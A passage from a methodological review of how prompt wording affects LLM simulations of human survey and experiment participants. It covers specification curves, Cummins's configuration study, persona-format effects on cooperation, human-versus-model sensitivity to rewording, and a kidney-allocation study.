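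Testing too broad a set of prompts can make a solid finding look fragile. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg showed the same problem in ordinary statistics, according to Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025). She reanalysed a prominent study and found that including unjustified analyses can greatly overstate uncertainty. She prefers "a few thoughtful models" to billions of regressions. *Validating LLMs in social science* (2026) points out that a set can also be too narrow, since comparing prompts identifies only the best of the limited variations the researcher thought of.

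### Answers, averages and conclusions

In another invented example, a researcher gives a model 200 stories about a driver who causes damage, deliberately in 100 and accidentally in the other 100, and asks whether the driver deserves punishment. The researcher wants to know whether the driver's intention affects the model's answers, and tries four prompts.

| Prompt | Answers that differ from prompt A | Punish, deliberate | Punish, accident | Difference |
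|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| B | 70 of 200 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 20 of 200 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 40 of 200 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Prompt B changes more than a third of the answers, but equally many in each direction, so both averages and the conclusion stay the same. Prompt C raises both averages by ten points but does not change the conclusion. Prompt D changes fewer answers than prompt B, but the effect of intention disappears.

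If *G* answers change from no to yes and *L* change from yes to no, out of *N*, then

share of answers that change = (*G* + *L*) / *N*

change in the average = (*G* − *L*) / *N*

The average can never move further than the individual answers do, and it may not move at all. A high share of changed answers is a problem for anyone who wants to predict individual responses, but it is a poor guide to whether a claim about the difference between two conditions still holds.

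Some answers will also change when the researcher runs the same prompt twice. If a model says yes to a question 70 per cent of the time, two samples will disagree in 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42 per cent of cases. The effect of rewording is the amount by which disagreement between the two wordings exceeds this rate.

Averaging over prompts can hide disagreement between them. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) compares simulated differences in loneliness between age groups with European survey data. Under three framings of the question, DeepSeek's estimates for France differed from the real gap by 0.545, −0.195 and −0.165. These errors average only 0.062, so the combined estimate looks better than any of the three. DeepSeek's gap had the same direction in all 12 combinations of country and framing. But a consistent direction can still be wrong, as it was for Mistral's gap in France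 under all three framings.

### Cummins's 252 configurations

Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, studied "silicon samples", simulated respondents meant to stand in for people. The human data came from 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one on their belief that people get what they deserve and the other on their gut feelings towards African-Americans and European-Americans.

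Cummins simulated all 85 people with nine models at several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, which gave 28 combinations. Cummins tested each combination with three amounts of demographic information (none, age and gender, or an extensive profile) and three ways of presenting the questions (all at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one question at a time), for a total of 252 configurations. Cummins then compared the usable configurations with the human data on three criteria.

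| Criterion | Human reference | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking people by belief in a just world (correlation with their real ranking) | 1 is perfect | −0.24 to 0.40 |
| Ranking people by racial preference | 1 is perfect | −0.29 to 0.22 |
| Distribution of belief in a just world (Wasserstein distance) | 0.05 between halves of the human sample | 0.04 to 0.36 for the middle 95% |
| Distribution of racial preference | 0.03 between halves | 0.03 to 0.12 for the middle 95% |
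| Correlation between the two questionnaires | 0.26 | −0.40 to 0.78 |

Depending on the configuration, a researcher would have concluded that, compared with other people, those who believe in a just world have a stronger racial preference, a weaker one, or about the same one. The closest estimate of the correlation, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, when it was given an extensive profile and asked one question at a time. Changing only the temperature, to 1.5, gave −0.18.

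Configurations that did well on one criterion were often poor on another. Those that ranked people better on belief in a just world also came closer to its distribution, but they tended to make larger errors on the correlation between the questionnaires. Most other relationships between criteria were close to zero. A good match on one criterion is therefore little reason to expect a good match on another, though the pattern is weaker than a trade-off.

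With only 85 people, some of the spread is also due to chance. If every configuration had the same true correlation of 0.21 (the average across configurations), random variation between samples of this size would spread the estimates from roughly −0.1 to 0.5. The actual estimates spread much more widely, from −0.40 to 0.78. Cummins found the same range even when only configurations with a temperature of zero, where a model's answers vary least, were included.

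The human correlation is uncertain too. When Cummins split the human sample in two and used one half to estimate the correlation in the other, the estimate was typically off by 0.24, compared with 0.26 for the simulated samples. How close a configuration comes to 0.26 is therefore partly luck. The configuration that most often came closer than the human half-sample gave the model no demographic information, so the model could not tell one respondent from another.

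In the 2026 version, Cummins added a second study, which repeated a well-known 2023 demonstration by Argyle and colleagues. They had used GPT-3 to fill in missing survey answers, and the pattern of associations between the answers had a correlation of 0.72 with the human pattern. Cummins ran the task for 500 respondents with 66 configurations, of which 53 gave enough usable answers. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The top figure may be unreliable, because the highest correlation among configurations with complete answers for at least 100 respondents was 0.78.

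GPT-3.5 with a temperature of 1.5 and a full profile did best in the second study, but ranked in the bottom third at recovering the correlation in the first. A configuration that works for one task may therefore not work for another.

These ranges reflect differences between models, temperatures and amounts of information as well as wording. In the first study, the amount of demographic information significantly predicted success on four of the five measures, while the presentation of the questions did so on only one. Someone who wants a stand-in for people can choose any of these settings, so the full range is the relevant one. The range should be narrower for someone describing a particular model, since they can't swap it for another.

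### How a choice of prompt can produce the preferred result

Researchers who pick a prompt after seeing the results can make a model look more similar to people or more different from them, and may do so without meaning to. If the first prompt gives a strange result, they may suspect the wording and rewrite it until the result looks sensible given what they expected.

Suppose that 70 per cent of the fair prompts for an experiment make a model match people and 30 per cent make it differ. A researcher who tries five of them at random has a 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent chance of finding at least one difference and a 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one match. Two teams with opposite expectations could therefore both find support, and readers who see only one prompt from each could not tell that the teams had studied the same behaviour.

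One paper reported that emotional phrases such as "This is very important to my career" improved models' performance by 115 per cent, but it had tested 11 phrases and emphasised the results of the best one. In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) averaged that paper's published results over all 11 phrases and found an improvement of 4.4 per cent on one group of tasks and 2.6 per cent overall.

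Cummins's data show that a configuration picked because it matches one group of participants may not match another. In half of the first study's sample, the best configuration gave a correlation of 0.169, close to the human correlation of 0.165. In the other half, the same configuration gave −0.02, while the human correlation was 0.357. In the second study, which had many more participants, the best configuration's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

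### Specification curves

One remedy is to report every defensible version of the prompt instead of choosing one. In a specification-curve analysis, the researcher lists the options for each choice, runs all the combinations, and sorts the results from lowest to highest. The top of the plot shows the sorted results as a curve, usually with a line at the human value. Below the curve, each option has a row of marks showing which results used it. If nearly all the marks for one role sentence are under the highest results, that sentence probably raises the result.

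In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied this method to simulated answers to three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They varied the model, the persona, the framing of the question, the style of the system prompt, the temperature and the number of worked examples. This made 432 combinations for each of six models, or 2,592 in total, and their analysis used 600 specifications.

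The difference between the political parties went in the same direction in 95 per cent of specifications on two of the questions, and in 83 per cent on the third. Crainic and colleagues shuffled the data to calculate the threshold for a real signal, which was about 49 per cent. But on the questions they considered well posed, the simulated gap between the parties was 1.71 to 2.17 times the real one. A researcher could use these simulations to predict which party favours a policy more, but would overestimate how divided the parties are.

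To find out which choices mattered most, they divided up the variance. For a choice with several options,

η² = Σₖ *n*ₖ(*ȳ*ₖ − *ȳ*)² / Σᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *ȳ*)²

where *y*ᵢ is a single result, *ȳ* is the mean of all results, and *ȳ*ₖ is the mean of the *n*ₖ results that used option *k*. A value of 0 means that the options have the same average, and 1 means that the choice explains all the variation. On gun control, the framing of the question had an η² of 0.160, compared with 0.065 for the choice of model. On the other two questions, the choice of model mattered most.

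No other choice explained more than 0.065 of the variance on gun control, so the separate effects of the six choices add up to at most 0.160 + 5 × 0.065 = 0.485, assuming that the options were evenly balanced. The rest must come from particular combinations of options or from random variation between samples. Testing one change at a time would have missed any effects of combinations.

The value of a specification curve depends on the set of versions it includes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) presents a curve for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. The standard index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if estimates move as far as the number does. Across 2,430 configurations, the index ranged from below 0 to above 1, so selective reporting could support either strong anchoring or none.

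However, those configurations include nine models, five questions and three distances between the number and a reasonable estimate. Asking a different question makes it a different experiment, so there is no reason to expect an effect of the same size. A curve for one model and one question, varying only the system prompt and the method of showing the number, would be a fairer measure of how much the prompt matters.

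### A persona's format and cooperation

Changing the format of a prompt can have a very large effect. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They gave each copy a persona with a certain strategic character, written in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of choices with the plain format and 23.0 per cent with the descriptive format. They ran each version 30 times, and the difference of 75.2 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 62.0 to 88.3.

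They also varied how they described the game (in neutral terms, in moral terms or in terms of risk) and how they presented earlier rounds (as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics). The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between any two versions of the prompt, in percentage points.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
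|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 (not significant) | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 (not significant) | 13.8 (not significant) | 1.0 (not significant) |

Part of the effect on GPT-5.2 comes from the two players reacting to each other. When it played against simple programs, such as one that always defects, switching from the plain to the descriptive persona changed its cooperation by an average of 27.1 points. Against a fixed program, the persona can change only one player's choices. When both players are copies of the model, a defection by one appears in the other's record of the game and may provoke a defection in return. Playing against a copy also increased the effect for Claude Haiku and Gemini, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek.

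Ye and colleagues treat the two personas as differing only in format. This is hard to achieve, because a prose description easily suggests more about a character than a plain statement of strategy does. If the longer text made the character sound more competitive, the model was responding to content, and the drop in cooperation was reasonable. Either way, a researcher who had written only one of the personas would have reported almost complete cooperation or mostly defection, and could not have told from the results that the other persona would change them.

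### Findings that survived rewording

Wording often matters much less than this. In their survey simulation that varied the length of respondents' profiles, Wang and colleagues also tested three prompts. One asked the model to immerse itself in the role of the respondent, one asked it to predict the respondent's most likely answer, and one was a short instruction to answer as a person with these traits. The table shows the percentage of cases in which three Qwen3 models correctly named the party that a German respondent felt closest to.

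| Model | Role-play: no profile | Role-play: full profile | Prediction: no profile | Prediction: full profile | Short role: no profile | Short role: full profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 26.5 | 28.8 | 28.4 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 25.8 | 32.9 | 27.3 | 37.8 | 26.4 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.5 | 41.3 | 21.0 | 42.8 | 18.8 | 39.7 |

With a full profile, changing the prompt moved accuracy by 3 to 5 points. With every prompt, a full profile improved accuracy, and larger models made better use of it. When the models saw only a fifth of the profile, the prompt determined whether the largest or the middle model was more accurate. The largest was 0.3 points ahead with the role-play prompt, but 0.4 and 1.6 points behind with the other two. These figures are averages, so the predictions for individual respondents may have changed more often than the figures suggest.

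Particular findings can also change a lot while the average barely moves. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 12 human studies for ten models and tested 45 hypotheses. Its main score estimates the probability that the human and simulated data support the same conclusion (an effect in one direction, an effect in the other, or no effect). Adding an instruction to act as a human participant lowered the average score by only 0.017, but scores rose by more than 0.02 on 15 hypotheses and fell by more than 0.02 on another 15. GPT-5 Nano's average score on strategic games fell from 0.62 to 0.39.

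Longer descriptions of the participant had similarly mixed effects. Adding demographic details raised the average score by 0.034. Adding a life story as well left the average almost unchanged, with 15 hypotheses improving and 11 getting worse. So the role sentence makes little difference to the benchmark as a whole, but it can still matter to a study of one effect.

One difference between models and people persisted across most of these changes. In a classic problem, people tend to prefer a guaranteed option when choosing between gains and a gamble when choosing between losses. With most combinations of model and participant description, the model favoured the guaranteed option in both cases.

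### Scoring errors and weak models

Some of the sensitivity that researchers report may come from how they score answers. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with each of two prompts. With the first prompt it always replies with a letter, but with the second it writes a quarter of its answers as full sentences that the scoring program cannot process. If this affects right and wrong answers equally, the measured score falls from 80 to 60 per cent even though the model's accuracy is unchanged. Ambiguous questions have a similar effect, because a small change of wording can lead a model to switch from one reasonable interpretation to another.

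Vaugrante and colleagues tested five prompting techniques that earlier papers had reported to affect how well models reason, such as asking for step-by-step thinking or telling the model that it is an expert. To avoid faulty questions, they picked 750 by hand from five benchmarks, and they also checked the scoring by hand. Across six models, asking for step-by-step thinking changed accuracy by 0 per cent on average, and the expert role and emotional phrases changed it by about 1 per cent. They name four causes of failed replications: inaccurate classification of answers, poor benchmarks, weak methods and changes in the models over time.

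The overall averages are fairly precise, since each rests on 4,500 answers per condition. The results for one model on one benchmark rest on only 150 questions, so even a real difference of several points would usually not be significant. Careful scoring removed most of the claimed effects, but some sensitivity to the prompt remained. Repeating the question significantly helped both Llama 3 models, and step-by-step thinking lowered the larger one's score on one benchmark by 11 points.

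All of these questions had a right answer. A model that can produce that answer may do so under many different prompts, which limits how much rewording can change its score. Questions about opinions, blame or cooperation have no right answer, so stable results on reasoning tests are weak evidence of how stable a model will be in a psychology experiment.

Scoring cannot explain sensitivity that appears before the model has written anything. Liu and Chu measured the probability that a model gave to a fixed target word, usually the correct option, so there were no replies to misread. For two prompts with the same meaning, they approximated the difference in log probability and derived an upper limit for it:

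|Δ log *P*| ≤ ‖gradient‖ × ‖Δ*h*‖

Here Δ*h* is the difference between the model's internal representations of the two prompts, and the gradient measures how strongly the log probability responds to a small change in the representation. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last, although one might expect a model to bring such prompts closer together as it processes them. The actual difference can be small even when the upper limit is high, but when Liu and Chu forced the distance to zero at a chosen layer, the model became less sensitive to wording.

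The largest model in that experiment had 4 billion parameters, so it may be that only weak models behave this way. Earlier evidence gives this some support. Moving all 25 budget choices into one prompt made two small models much less consistent but hardly affected GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and reversing the answer options also affected small models most.

The cooperation experiment is the best evidence that scoring errors and weak models don't fully explain why results change with the prompt. The players could only cooperate or defect, so their answers were hard to misread. GPT-5.2, a far stronger model than those Liu and Chu tested, was about ten times as sensitive to the persona's format as DeepSeek V3.2. Cummins also found no general advantage for newer models over older ones.

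Results also varied with the prompt in the loneliness study, from October 2026. For Sweden, one of its models, Terra, simulated an age gap that ranged from −1.70 to 0.90 across the three framings. Reversing the answer options changed the sign of Terra's gap for France, but that test used only six samples per combination of conditions, so chance may explain some of the change. The gaps simulated by Mistral and DeepSeek kept their signs in that test.

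Sensitivity to the prompt has therefore probably shrunk for questions with a clear right answer, but there is no good evidence that it has shrunk for social judgements and choices. A more direct test would be to give current models several fair prompts for the same experiment, have people code every reply by hand, and compare the spread in results with the spread under automatic scoring.

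## Whether people react to the same changes of wording

When a small change to the prompt changes a model's answers, it is tempting to conclude that the model is unlike people. The argument has three steps:

1. A small change of wording changes the model's answers.
2. The same change would not affect people's answers.
3. Therefore the model does not respond as people do.

*Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (Li, Papay and Klinger, 2025) describes the second step as largely assumed but unexplored. It is sometimes false. In the Gallup poll about Clinton and Gore, reversing the order of two questions moved people's answers by 7 or 8 points. People also choose differently when the same outcomes are described as lives lost rather than lives saved.

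In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent rewording raised the share of model responses choosing option B from 4.3 to 68.8 per cent. This doesn't show that models are more sensitive than people, who might shift too. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) compares models with students. Switching the wording between gains and losses changed how often two of the models chose the safe option by 28 to 66 percentage points. Among students who had looked at little or no extra information, the difference was 19 points. The student figure is rough because students decided how much to read and saw each topic in only one wording. The same paper cites evidence that reasoning models largely ignore this kind of framing, which would make them more consistent than the students but less like them.

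### Two ways to differ from people

A model can respond to a change of form that people ignore, such as capital letters in a list of options, yet miss a change of meaning that people notice, such as "wrongfully convicted" becoming "rightfully convicted". A single score for prompt sensitivity therefore can't show how human-like a model is. Making a model less sensitive to its prompt would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

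It is not always obvious whether a change of wording affects the meaning. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two paraphrases can fairly be read differently, a model that answers them differently has not necessarily failed. Human answers help show whether the meaning changed, but different answers from people don't prove that it did, since people react to gain and loss wording even when the facts are identical.

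*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) uses a design that can detect both problems. Respondents rate the motives of a Dr Bauer in three versions of each scenario: the original, one that adds a sentence stating his motive, and one that adds that he "did this on a Tuesday afternoon". Only the stated motive should change the ratings.

### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

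Webson and Pavlick (2022) found that models did about equally well with helpful, irrelevant and misleading instructions. They concluded that models might not use instructions as people do, but they had only assumed how people would behave. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption.

The underlying task was to judge whether a sentence follows from a passage. One passage says that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe, and the sentence says that a female rabbit is a buck. A misleading instruction asked whether the passage and the sentence had many similar words. The right answer to that question is yes, but the sentence doesn't follow from the passage. The two tasks had opposite right answers on every misleading item, so an answer showed which task the respondent was doing. In the irrelevant condition,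 an unrelated remark, for example about housing policy, replaced the instruction.

Webson and colleagues used 22 instructions and 194 items, and analysed answers from 504 people. Each person saw the test item first, so they could not learn from other items. People did about as well with irrelevant remarks as with proper instructions. After one remark about English grammar, they answered correctly 79 per cent of the time, while the four models scored between 67 and 83 per cent. The models' success without useful instructions was therefore not evidence that they differed from people.

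When the instructions were misleading, people generally did what they were asked, while most models tended to go on judging whether the sentence followed from the passage. When the instruction asked whether passage and sentence had the same meaning, people scored 0 on the underlying task, T0++ and GPT-4 scored 1, and Flan-T5 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.6. Across all the misleading instructions, GPT-4 came closest to people, although its scores varied widely. These models date from 2023 or earlier, so their results are now mainly of historical interest.

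The human results have limits too. Judging whether a sentence follows is a natural guess when nobody has explained the task, and people might not guess another task so easily. People also don't always stick to the instructions. In a small pilot, the researchers asked a student about paraphrases but gave feedback based on the underlying task. The student soon worked out that task and did it instead.

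### The same altered instructions for annotators and models

Li and colleagues studied annotation, in which people or models assign labels to texts. They wrote many versions of the instructions and tested them on five open models, all from 2024 or earlier. For two of the tasks, rating offensiveness and identifying emotions, they also tested ten versions on people. Ten annotators labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task.

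The table shows whether each change significantly altered people's answers, and how much it changed the models' answers on average. The model figures are Jensen–Shannon divergences, which are 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution and increase as the distributions become more different.

| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness: people changed? | Offensiveness: models | Emotion: people changed? | Emotion: models |
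|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different number of labels | Yes | 0.47 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Stronger or weaker labels | Yes | 0.33 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Synonyms for the labels | Not tested | Not tested | Yes | 0.42 |
| Request for a confidence score | Yes | 0.35 | No | 0.16 |
| Added definitions | Yes | 0.27 | No | 0.11 |
| Labels in another order | Yes | 0.27 | No | 0.21 |
| Typing error in a label | No | 0.23 | Yes | 0.25 |
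| Labels in capitals | No | 0.25 | No | 0.15 |
| Request for a justification | Not tested | Not tested | No | 0.18 |
| Request to be careful | No | 0.09 | Yes | 0.07 |
| Small change to a conjunction | No | 0.06 | No | 0.03 |

Changing the labels themselves affected both people and models. Capital letters were the clearest example of a change that affected only the models. In the emotion task, the request to be careful changed people's answers but hardly affected the models.

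Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and label order affect people less than models. The results of their significance tests are more mixed, since each of these changes affected people in one of the two tasks. The tests are also not very reliable. They treat every answer as independent, although each annotator labelled about 20 texts, and about one of the 18 tests would be significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The results for label order, confidence scores and carefulness were only just significant, whereas those for new labels are much stronger.

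The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure is probably noise, so people may not be less stable than models. Even the change to a conjunction gave people a divergence of 0.31 or 0.32. If half of all people would call a comment offensive, two random groups of ten given identical instructions will typically differ by about 22 percentage points, while two sets of 100 samples, the number drawn from each model, will differ by about 7. Giving the original instructions to a second group of annotators would have shown how much of the 0.32 was due to chance.

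Li and colleagues recognise this problem and rely more on how the divergences vary from one change to another. The standard deviation of the divergences was 0.14 for models and only 0.03 for people, which suggests that people are less sensitive to which change is made. But Li and colleagues chose six of the nine changes in each task because those changes had affected the models most, least or by a middling amount, which exaggerates the variation for models. Some annotators may also have stopped reading the instructions once they knew the task, so inattention could partly explain their stability.

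### Changes of meaning in moral scenarios

Schröder and colleagues reworded 30 moral scenarios to test whether models respond to changes of meaning. The fuller account, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025), reports that 374 people rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. The table gives average ratings for five scenarios before and after rewording.

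| Original action | Changed to | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps for stray cats | rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
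| Driving an hour out of the way to collect a friend | a second | 3.14 → 3.01 | 3.78 → 3.76 |

In the last scenario, people also ignored the change, so the model's stable rating is human-like. Across all 30 scenarios, however, people's ratings changed much more than any model's.

| Respondent | Average shift in rating | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Correlation with people: original | Correlation with people: reworded |
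|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Centaur is Llama 3.1 with extra training on human experiments, but that training made almost no difference. With only 30 scenarios, the correlation between original and reworded ratings was not significantly higher for the two models than for people. A more direct test, which compared regression lines, did show that both models reacted differently from people.

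The shifts are more informative than the correlations. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), model and human averages were almost perfectly correlated, but the model's ratings differed from people's on most scenarios and covered a much narrower range.

One objection is that the new scenarios are odd, and a reader could take "shave" for a misprint of "shame". People and models were both warned that surprising words were not errors, but the models might have needed a clearer warning. Only the models saw examples of rated scenarios, and these may have pulled their ratings towards the usual answers. None of the four models is recent, so the study can't show how a 2026 model would respond. Cummins contrasts the study with somewhat more optimistic work in which some models, with careful prompts, came close to the distribution of human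 answers. Approximating that distribution is different from changing an answer when the meaning changes.

### Centaur without its instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur could predict people's choices without the task instructions. They used the four tasks on which its predictions had been best. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the record of what the participant had seen and done. In another they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than specialised cognitive models in all four tasks. When given only the sequence of choices, it outperformed those models in two.

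Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical patterns and doesn't truly understand the instructions. But its predictions were significantly worse without the proper instructions, so the instructions had some effect. The order to output J is also a less decisive test than it seems, because Centaur is meant to predict a particular person and the prompt still contained that person's earlier choices. If those choices broke the rule, a good forecaster would give them more weight than the rule. The student in Webson's pilot likewise let feedback override the instruction. The result is still worrying for anyone using Centaur to predict how people would respond to new instructions, because past choices would then be a poor guide.

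### Giving people the model's wording

After adapting human materials for a model, researchers can test people on the adapted version too. Berent and Sansiveri (2024) did this in *Davinci the Dualist* when studying whether people and GPT-3 treat the mind as separate from the body. They asked whether each of 80 psychological traits would show up in a brain scan. Half were thoughts, such as telling right from wrong, and half were emotions or actions. Their measure was the share of yes answers for emotions and actions minus the share for thoughts.

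Earlier participants had read about the brain scan once, at the start. GPT-3 had no memory between questions, so Berent and Sansiveri repeated the scenario in every prompt. The difference was 0.16 for the earlier participants and between 0.02 and 0.09 for GPT-3, depending on which of five wordings it received. To check whether the new wording explained the gap, they gave one of the five wordings to 20 new people. The difference was 0.25 for these people and 0.04 for GPT-3 with the same text, so the gap wasn't due to people and GPT-3 reading different words.

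The same check is harder to interpret for GPT-3.5. Its difference was 0.82 with one wording and 0.99 with another, but 0 with the wording that people also read, because it answered no to everything in that case. People saw only that wording, so nobody knows whether the other four would have changed their answers.

In a further study, about whether the traits survive death, researchers had told people, but not GPT-3.5, to assume that an afterlife exists. Berent and Sansiveri swapped the instructions. GPT-3.5 always answered no, with or without the assumption. Among people, the difference between thoughts and other traits was 0.13 with the assumption and 0.03 without it, and without it most of their answers were also no. Much of the original contrast between people and the model therefore came from an instruction that only people had received.

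### Subtracting the human change

The gap between model and people was defined earlier with a fixed human mean, *h*. If people also react to wording, the human mean depends on the prompt too, and the gap becomes

*g*(*p*) = *m*(*p*) − *h*(*p*)

For two wordings, A and B, the useful comparison is the model's change minus the human change:

*D* = [*m*(B) − *m*(A)] − [*h*(B) − *h*(A)] = *g*(B) − *g*(A)

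In the earlier example about a driver's blame, the human mean was 62, and switching from the first prompt (A) to the second (B) moved the gap from +13 to −2. Suppose the researcher now gives wording B to new participants, and their mean is 50. The model's mean with that wording was 60, so the gap is +10 rather than −2, and *D* is −15 − (−12) = −3. The model is harsher than people with both wordings, and most of the shift that made it look unstable also occurs in people.

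The same calculation can reveal either of the two failures.

| Invented change | Model's change | Human change | *D* | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "To blame" becomes "deserves blame" | −15 | −12 | −3 | Both react in nearly the same way |
| The question moves to its own line | −15 | 0 | −15 | The model reacts to form that people ignore |
| The damage becomes deliberate | +2 | +25 | −23 | The model ignores meaning that people notice |

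The last two values of *D* are both negative, so researchers need to report the two changes as well as their difference. In the scenario about the elder's beard, GPT-4o-mini's rating rose by 0.08 and people's by 3.42, which gives a *D* of −3.34.

If a study aims to describe a model, *D* shows whether the model reacts to wording as people do. If it uses the model in place of people, for example to predict how a new wording would affect a survey, *D* is the error in the model's prediction.

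Each wording requires new human data. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points and a separate group of *n* people answers each wording, the standard error of the human change is

SE = 25 × √(2 / *n*)

To estimate the change to within 5 points with 95 per cent confidence, *n* must be about 192 people per wording, or 384 for two wordings. Li and colleagues paid annotators £9 an hour, plus a third for the recruitment platform's fee. At that rate, a five-minute survey costs £1 per person, so two wordings would cost £384 and a set of 16 about £3,070. The original study's participants can serve as the group for its wording only if the new participants come from a similar population.

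Asking each person both versions of a question requires far fewer people than using separate groups. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, about 39 people would give the same precision. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) took this approach in a survey of 15 people, who rated pairs of prompts that differed only in surface wording. But people may notice the repetition and try to be consistent, which a model answering in separate sessions cannot do. Separate groups are therefore the fairer comparison unless enough other questions come between the two wordings.

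Researchers can also save money by testing people only on the wordings that alter the conclusion. But picking the wordings that changed the model's answers most makes the model look more sensitive to wording than people are, partly because some of those changes were due to chance. Choosing a few wordings before seeing the model's results would reduce this bias. Some changes, such as asking for a JSON object, have no sensible human version, so researchers can report only their effect on the model.

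## Showing that a difference is not an artefact of the prompt

To check whether a difference between a model and people is real, a researcher can list the ways the prompt might have produced it and test them one at a time. Hosseini and colleagues did this more thoroughly than most in an August 2026 study of whether a patient's responsibility for an illness affects who gets a scarce kidney. Their main finding held in every check they ran, but some of the smaller effects they found are about the same size as the effect of changing the format.

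### The kidney study

The human data come from *Should responsibility affect who gets a kidney?* (Chan, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), which reports two online experiments. In both, Patient A and Patient B need the same kidney and are alike except that B has an unhealthy habit.

In the first experiment, A gets the kidney because of B's habit. Each of 188 people read eight scenarios, two for each of four habits (heavy drinking, drug abuse, smoking and unhealthy eating). B stopped the habit after the diagnosis in one and continued it in the other. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether B was responsible for the habit, for the kidney failure and for not getting the kidney.

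In the second experiment, B has given up the habit and has the same prospects as A. This time 445 people chose whether the kidney should go to A, to B or to one of the two at random. Each person read three scenarios, about drinking, drugs and smoking, in one of three versions. The patients knew that the habit could damage their kidneys, could easily have found out, or had no easy way of knowing. People also rated four statements on a seven-point scale. One was that it would be unfair to base the decision on B's habit.

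Hosseini and colleagues gave both experiments to 12 models released between December 2024 and April 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of the models ran both with and without reasoning, which makes 19 configurations. Each configuration completed ten sessions per condition at a temperature of 1. Each session presented the scenarios sequentially in a single conversation, so the model could see its earlier answers. The printed prompts ask for all the answers about a scenario in one reply, so the questions within each scenario formed a battery.

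People gave the kidney to Patient A in 67.6 per cent of choices and to B in 3.2 per cent, and left it to chance in the remaining 29 per cent or so. The models left it to chance in 82.6 per cent of trials. They also rated deciding on the basis of B's habit as more unfair than people did, with an average of 5.6 compared with 3.9. Hosseini and colleagues call this a judgment–consequence gap, because the models mostly agreed that B was responsible but this did not affect who got the kidney.

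### Testing the rival explanations

Earlier answers in the conversation might have led the models to keep choosing at random. Hosseini and colleagues therefore reran all 19 configurations with every question in its own prompt, and the random share fell from 83 to 64 per cent. That leaves at most 36 per cent for Patient A, far below the human figure, so the gap runs in the same direction without the conversation. But the models' random share was 53 points above people's in the conversation and only 35 points above it in separate prompts, so about a third of the gap came from the format. The conversation therefore inflated this gap, although Hosseini and colleagues write that it "does not create or inflate" any of their key patterns.

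Neither format matches what people did in the second experiment. Each person read three scenarios, all in the same version, but a model's session covered 18, because Hosseini and colleagues put all the versions in one conversation and added three in which someone had misinformed the patients. A conversation with three scenarios in a single version would have been the closest match.

The models might have favoured an option because its label contained the word "randomly". To test this, Hosseini and colleagues tried other labels on five of the models, four of which they ran both with and without reasoning.

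| Label for the third option | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

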